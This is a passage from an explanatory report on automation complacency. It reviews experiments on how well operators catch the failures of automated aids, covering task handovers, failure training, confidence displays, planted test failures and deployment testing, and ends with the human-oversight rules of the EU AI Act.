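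All the groups caught few of the aid's failures in the first 40 minutes. After the ten minutes of manual work, both groups that used handovers caught significantly more. The benefit appeared during the remaining 40 minutes of the experiment, and it is unknown how much longer it would have lasted. The participants may be the same people as in the similar 1993 experiment by Mouloua and colleagues, so it is unsafe to count the two experiments as independent.

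People miss more malfunctions during the handover because they work without the aid for ten minutes. In the Navy experiment, people caught an average of 75% of malfunctions by hand and 33% of a constant aid's failures. At those rates, if 16 malfunctions occur in ten minutes, a person working by hand misses four. A person working with an aid that catches 87.5% of them misses about 1.3, so the handover lets through about 2.7 extra malfunctions.

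Over the next 40 minutes, the aid misses eight malfunctions. To make up for the handover, the person has to catch 2.7 more of those eight than before, doubling their detection rate from 33% to 67%. An improvement of about that size is possible, but it would produce no net gain.

Handovers make more sense when the person can practise at low risk, in a simulator or during a quiet period. The aid could also keep running in the background and step in if the person is too slow, which would avoid most of the extra misses. That arrangement would need its own trial, since a person who knows the aid will step in may not try as hard.

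Handing the task back only to people who are monitoring badly is harder outside a laboratory, although it sounds more efficient. The experimenters knew when the aid had failed, so they could tell who had missed a failure. In normal operation, nobody knows when the aid has failed unless someone plants failures on purpose.

### Training with failures

Warning people that an aid can fail reduces complacency much less than letting them experience a failure. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey taught 24 engineering students to supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an aid that detected and diagnosed faults. They warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For half of the students, the aid also missed two of the ten faults during training, and the experimenters made sure they knew about the misses.

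The students then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. It handled the first nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% failed to notice the missed fault in time, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses in training. The second group had also been checking more before the miss. While the aid was reporting no fault, they made about 19 requests for information a minute, compared with 14 in the first group, so luck is unlikely to explain their better result.

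The difference almost disappeared when the aid missed another fault soon afterwards. Only 22% of the students who had only heard the warning overlooked the second miss, apparently because they had learned from the first what the others had learned in training. The benefit of the training was therefore confined to the first failure, which may be the only one in many real jobs.

The training did not help the students catch wrong advice. When the aid misdiagnosed the last fault, 74% of them ordered the wrong repair, with almost no difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with the reverse pattern. People who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not check more when the aid was silent.

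Training people on one kind of failure can leave them very vulnerable to another. In a further experiment, 45 people trained for three and a half hours with an aid that was either fully reliable, prone to misses or prone to wrong diagnoses, and took a three-hour test a week later. Those who had trained with misses were very ready to accept a wrong diagnosis. The differences in trust that the training had created disappeared during the test.

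Trainers should therefore stage each kind of failure an aid can produce, and repeat the exercise from time to time. They also need to keep trainees from becoming too distrustful. An aid that misses two faults in ten during training looks much worse than most aids in service, and trainees who expect the same rate on the job may start to reject good advice.

Training people to divide their attention better is promising, but less evidence supports it. Ordinary practice on the MATB did not reduce complacency, but practice alone doesn't teach people where to look. Bagheri and Jamieson calculated that their participants looked at the fuel display too much and the tracking display too little, which suggests what to teach. A trial would have to show that people still divide their attention better after the coaching ends.

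### Confidence, explanations and raw data

Showing the aid's confidence in each recommendation can help people decide which ones to doubt, if that confidence is well founded.

Suppose an aid shows high confidence in half of its cases. It is right in 95% of those and 55% of the others, or 75% overall. A person who is right 72% of the time alone could follow the aid when it is confident and use their own judgement otherwise. If they are still right in 72% of the low-confidence cases, they would be right 83.5% of the time overall, compared with 75% if they always followed the aid. But cases that are hard for the aid are often hard for people too. If the person is right in only 60% of the low-confidence cases, the total falls to 77.5%.

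The best evidence for showing operators an aid's confidence comes from 30 instructor pilots who each flew 28 approaches in a moving flight simulator, with an aid that helped them deal with ice on the aircraft. Half of them knew only the aid's overall reliability, and the other half saw continual updates on its confidence. The second group had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. Showing confidence will help less with silent failures, because the display may not show low confidence when the aid has missed a problem.

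Explaining advice is different from showing confidence in it, and the evidence for explanations is mixed. An explanation can make a good aid quicker to use without making its errors easier to catch. In the vehicle experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, people who saw how the aid had calculated its scores reported a lower workload and took 13.5 seconds on average to reach a correct decision, against 18 seconds for those who saw less. But with the 90% accurate aid, people rejected 65% of its wrong recommendations when they had the full explanation and 67% when they didn't. With the 65% accurate aid and a full explanation, they rejected 76%.

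Users also need access to the raw data. Without it, they have little chance of catching a silent failure, so *d* is close to zero and joint performance can hardly exceed the aid's own reliability. That access must also be easy. In the earlier model of checking, where failures last until someone notices them, the best interval between checks is proportional to the square root of the effort each check takes. If designers cut that effort to a quarter, a sensible user will check twice as often.

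Easy access to data doesn't guarantee that people will use it well. The students in the life-support experiment could call up every relevant reading with a mouse click. While the aid was still giving correct diagnoses, students who later caught its wrong one checked 89% of the relevant readings on average, compared with 49% for those who later missed it. But a fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had first looked at everything they needed to prove it wrong. Software that logs what people open can therefore reveal some complacency, but it won't detect people who look at the readings without taking them in.

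### Accountability and competing work

Making people answerable for accuracy takes little effort, but it may not work on professionals. Students made fewer errors with an automated aid when Skitka, Mosier and Burdick held them accountable. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues then tried this with airline-type pilots in simulated flights and found no significant change in performance. Perhaps pilots already feel responsible for the aircraft, so an experimenter's reminder adds nothing.

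Reducing the operator's other work has better support. On the MATB, people with nothing else to do caught nearly all the aid's failures, while those who also had to fly caught 33%. With an aid that is 87.5% reliable, joint performance would be about 99% if the operator caught 95% of its failures, compared with 92% if the operator caught 33%. In practice, this means adding staff or giving the same person fewer tasks.

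Organisations often buy automation so that one person can do more, but the extra tasks then take up the attention that person needs to supervise it. A hospital that gives its radiologists an aid and then raises the number of scans they must read each hour may lose some of the safety the aid provides. Before counting the higher output as a gain, the hospital should find out how well radiologists catch the aid's errors at the new pace.

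### Should an aid's reliability vary on purpose?

The best argument for deliberately making an aid worse comes from the alternating aid in the Navy experiment. This aid was often poor, handling about 72% of malfunctions on average, but its users caught 82% of the rest, so together they handled 95%. By the earlier estimate, the constant 87.5% aid and its users handle only 92%.

But the poor spells did harm, because in each one the aid missed five malfunctions it could have handled. If people had monitored a steady 87.5%-reliable aid as well as they monitored the alternating one, joint performance would have been 98%. The experiment showed that people monitor better when an aid's behaviour gives them a reason to keep checking. Designers should look for a way to provide that reason without making the aid miss real malfunctions.

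Designers could have the software occasionally simulate a problem that the aid appears to miss, while the aid goes on handling every real problem it can. If the person overlooks the simulated problem, the software immediately reveals that it was a test. Airport security already uses a similar method, with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage.

Planted failures would also give people more to find when they look, which Bagheri and Jamieson thought might help keep them checking. But an operator might waste time on a simulated fault during a real emergency, or dismiss a real fault as another test. The software would need to stop planting failures when the workload is high, but that is when people are most likely to neglect the aid.

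### Testing before and after deployment

All the trials of remedies described here took place in laboratories or simulators. Professional pilots took part in the trials of confidence displays and accountability. The advice on handing tasks back, training with failures, explaining recommendations and removing competing work is based only on laboratory tasks. An organisation therefore can't assume that a remedy will work for its own staff and should test the aid with the people who will use it.

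The test should measure how many planted failures people catch while doing their normal work. Testers should include both silent misses and wrong advice, since people who catch one kind of failure well can still miss the other. They should also record false alarms and measure reliability in a way that suits the job.

A comparison group should do the same work without the aid and receive the same instructions about which tasks matter most, a safeguard the Navy experiment lacked. Testers can then compare how the person and the aid perform together with how each would perform alone.

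The aid should fail about as rarely in the test as it will in use, which makes testing slow. If an aid handles 99.9% of malfunctions, and malfunctions arrive at the MATB's rate of 16 every ten minutes, a person will meet one failure about every ten and a half hours. If testers plant many more failures to save time, people may catch a larger share of them than they would in practice. In the life-support experiment, 80% of the students without failure training overlooked the aid's first miss, but averaging over both of its misses would have given them a miss rate of about 51%.

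Testing many people with one failure each is safer. If 10 of 20 people catch the failure, the true detection rate could be between about 28% and 72%. Narrowing that range to 40–60% takes nearly 100 people. A small hospital or airline can't do this alone, so manufacturers or regulators would have to pool results from several sites.

Testers should repeat the exercise after each upgrade, because a better aid can change how people monitor. Suppose an upgrade raises an aid's reliability from 90% to 95%, but its users' detection rate falls from 80% to 50%. Joint performance then drops from 98% to 97.5%. When an upgrade halves an aid's failures, more problems get through only if users miss more than twice the share they missed before. That is impossible if they already miss half or more, so the risk is greatest where people have been monitoring well.

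An upgrade can also move the errors to places where users have learned not to look. A new version of a diagnostic program might make fewer mistakes overall but miss a condition that the old one always caught. Overall accuracy would not reveal this, so the planted failures should include cases that the previous version handled correctly.

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include many systems used in hiring, medicine and critical infrastructure. The people overseeing them must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or override its output, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the Act calls automation bias.

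An amendment has postponed these duties, *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026. For systems in listed fields such as hiring, the start moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

The life-support experiment suggests that a provider would achieve little by trying to meet the requirement about automation bias with a warning in the manual or a short training course. Practice with staged failures would be a more credible measure, though it too has been tried only in simulations.

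Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. With some exceptions for policing and border control, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If each person catches half of the wrong matches and their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch 75%. The gain is smaller if both find the same wrong matches convincing, or if each checks less carefully because someone else is checking too.

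The article requires oversight to be effective, but it does not set a minimum detection rate or prescribe a test with planted errors. A provider would still find it hard to show that oversight is effective without measuring how many of the system's errors people catch.
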